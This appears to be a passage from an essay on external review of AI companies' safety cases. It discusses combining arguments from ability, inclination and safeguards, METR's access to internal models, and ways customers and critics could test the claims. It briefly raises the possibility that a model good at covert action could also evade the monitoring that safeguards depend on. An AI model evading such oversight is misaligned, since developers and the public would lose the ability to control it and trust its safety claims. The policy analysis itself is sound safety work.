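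Confidence is higher when separate arguments support the same claim. If either of two independent arguments would be enough, and each has an 80 percent chance of being sound, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one is. Anthropic's case in August partly followed this structure, with arguments from ability, inclination and safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues in effect accepted mainly the argument from ability, which left much less protection if it failed. The arguments also may not be independent, since a model good enough at acting covertly to defeat the argument from ability could also evade the monitoring that the argument from safeguards depends on.

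### Parties with no part in these reviews

The assessors in these arrangements are mostly AI safety specialists who tend to share methods and worries with the safety staff whose work they check, so they might overlook the same things. In spring 2026 METR could compare several companies, as a regulator can, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to internal models and private information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But that access doesn't give METR a customer's experience of a model or an opponent's reasons for distrusting one.

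Commercial users could test some of the claims directly. Anthropic argues, for example, that catastrophic harm is less likely to come from outside use of its models than from internal use, and that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent it. A bank that runs thousands of AI agents would know whether anybody reads its own monitoring alerts. Anthropic is working with the consulting firm Accenture and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Both may bring commercial experience, but Anthropic has engaged or approached them as evaluators, not as representatives of its customers.

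Hostile critics have less access to the process. Bak-Coleman and Gyges argue about the evaluators' jobs, friends and funders, which they can investigate from public sources, but they cannot examine the monitoring failures that Anthropic left out of its public report. A company has understandable reasons to withhold such material from someone who may publish it or use it in a campaign. It could start by letting a critic it did not choose submit defeaters to the public version, which METR would check against the private one. METR could then report which defeaters the confidential evidence answered, without showing the critic that evidence.
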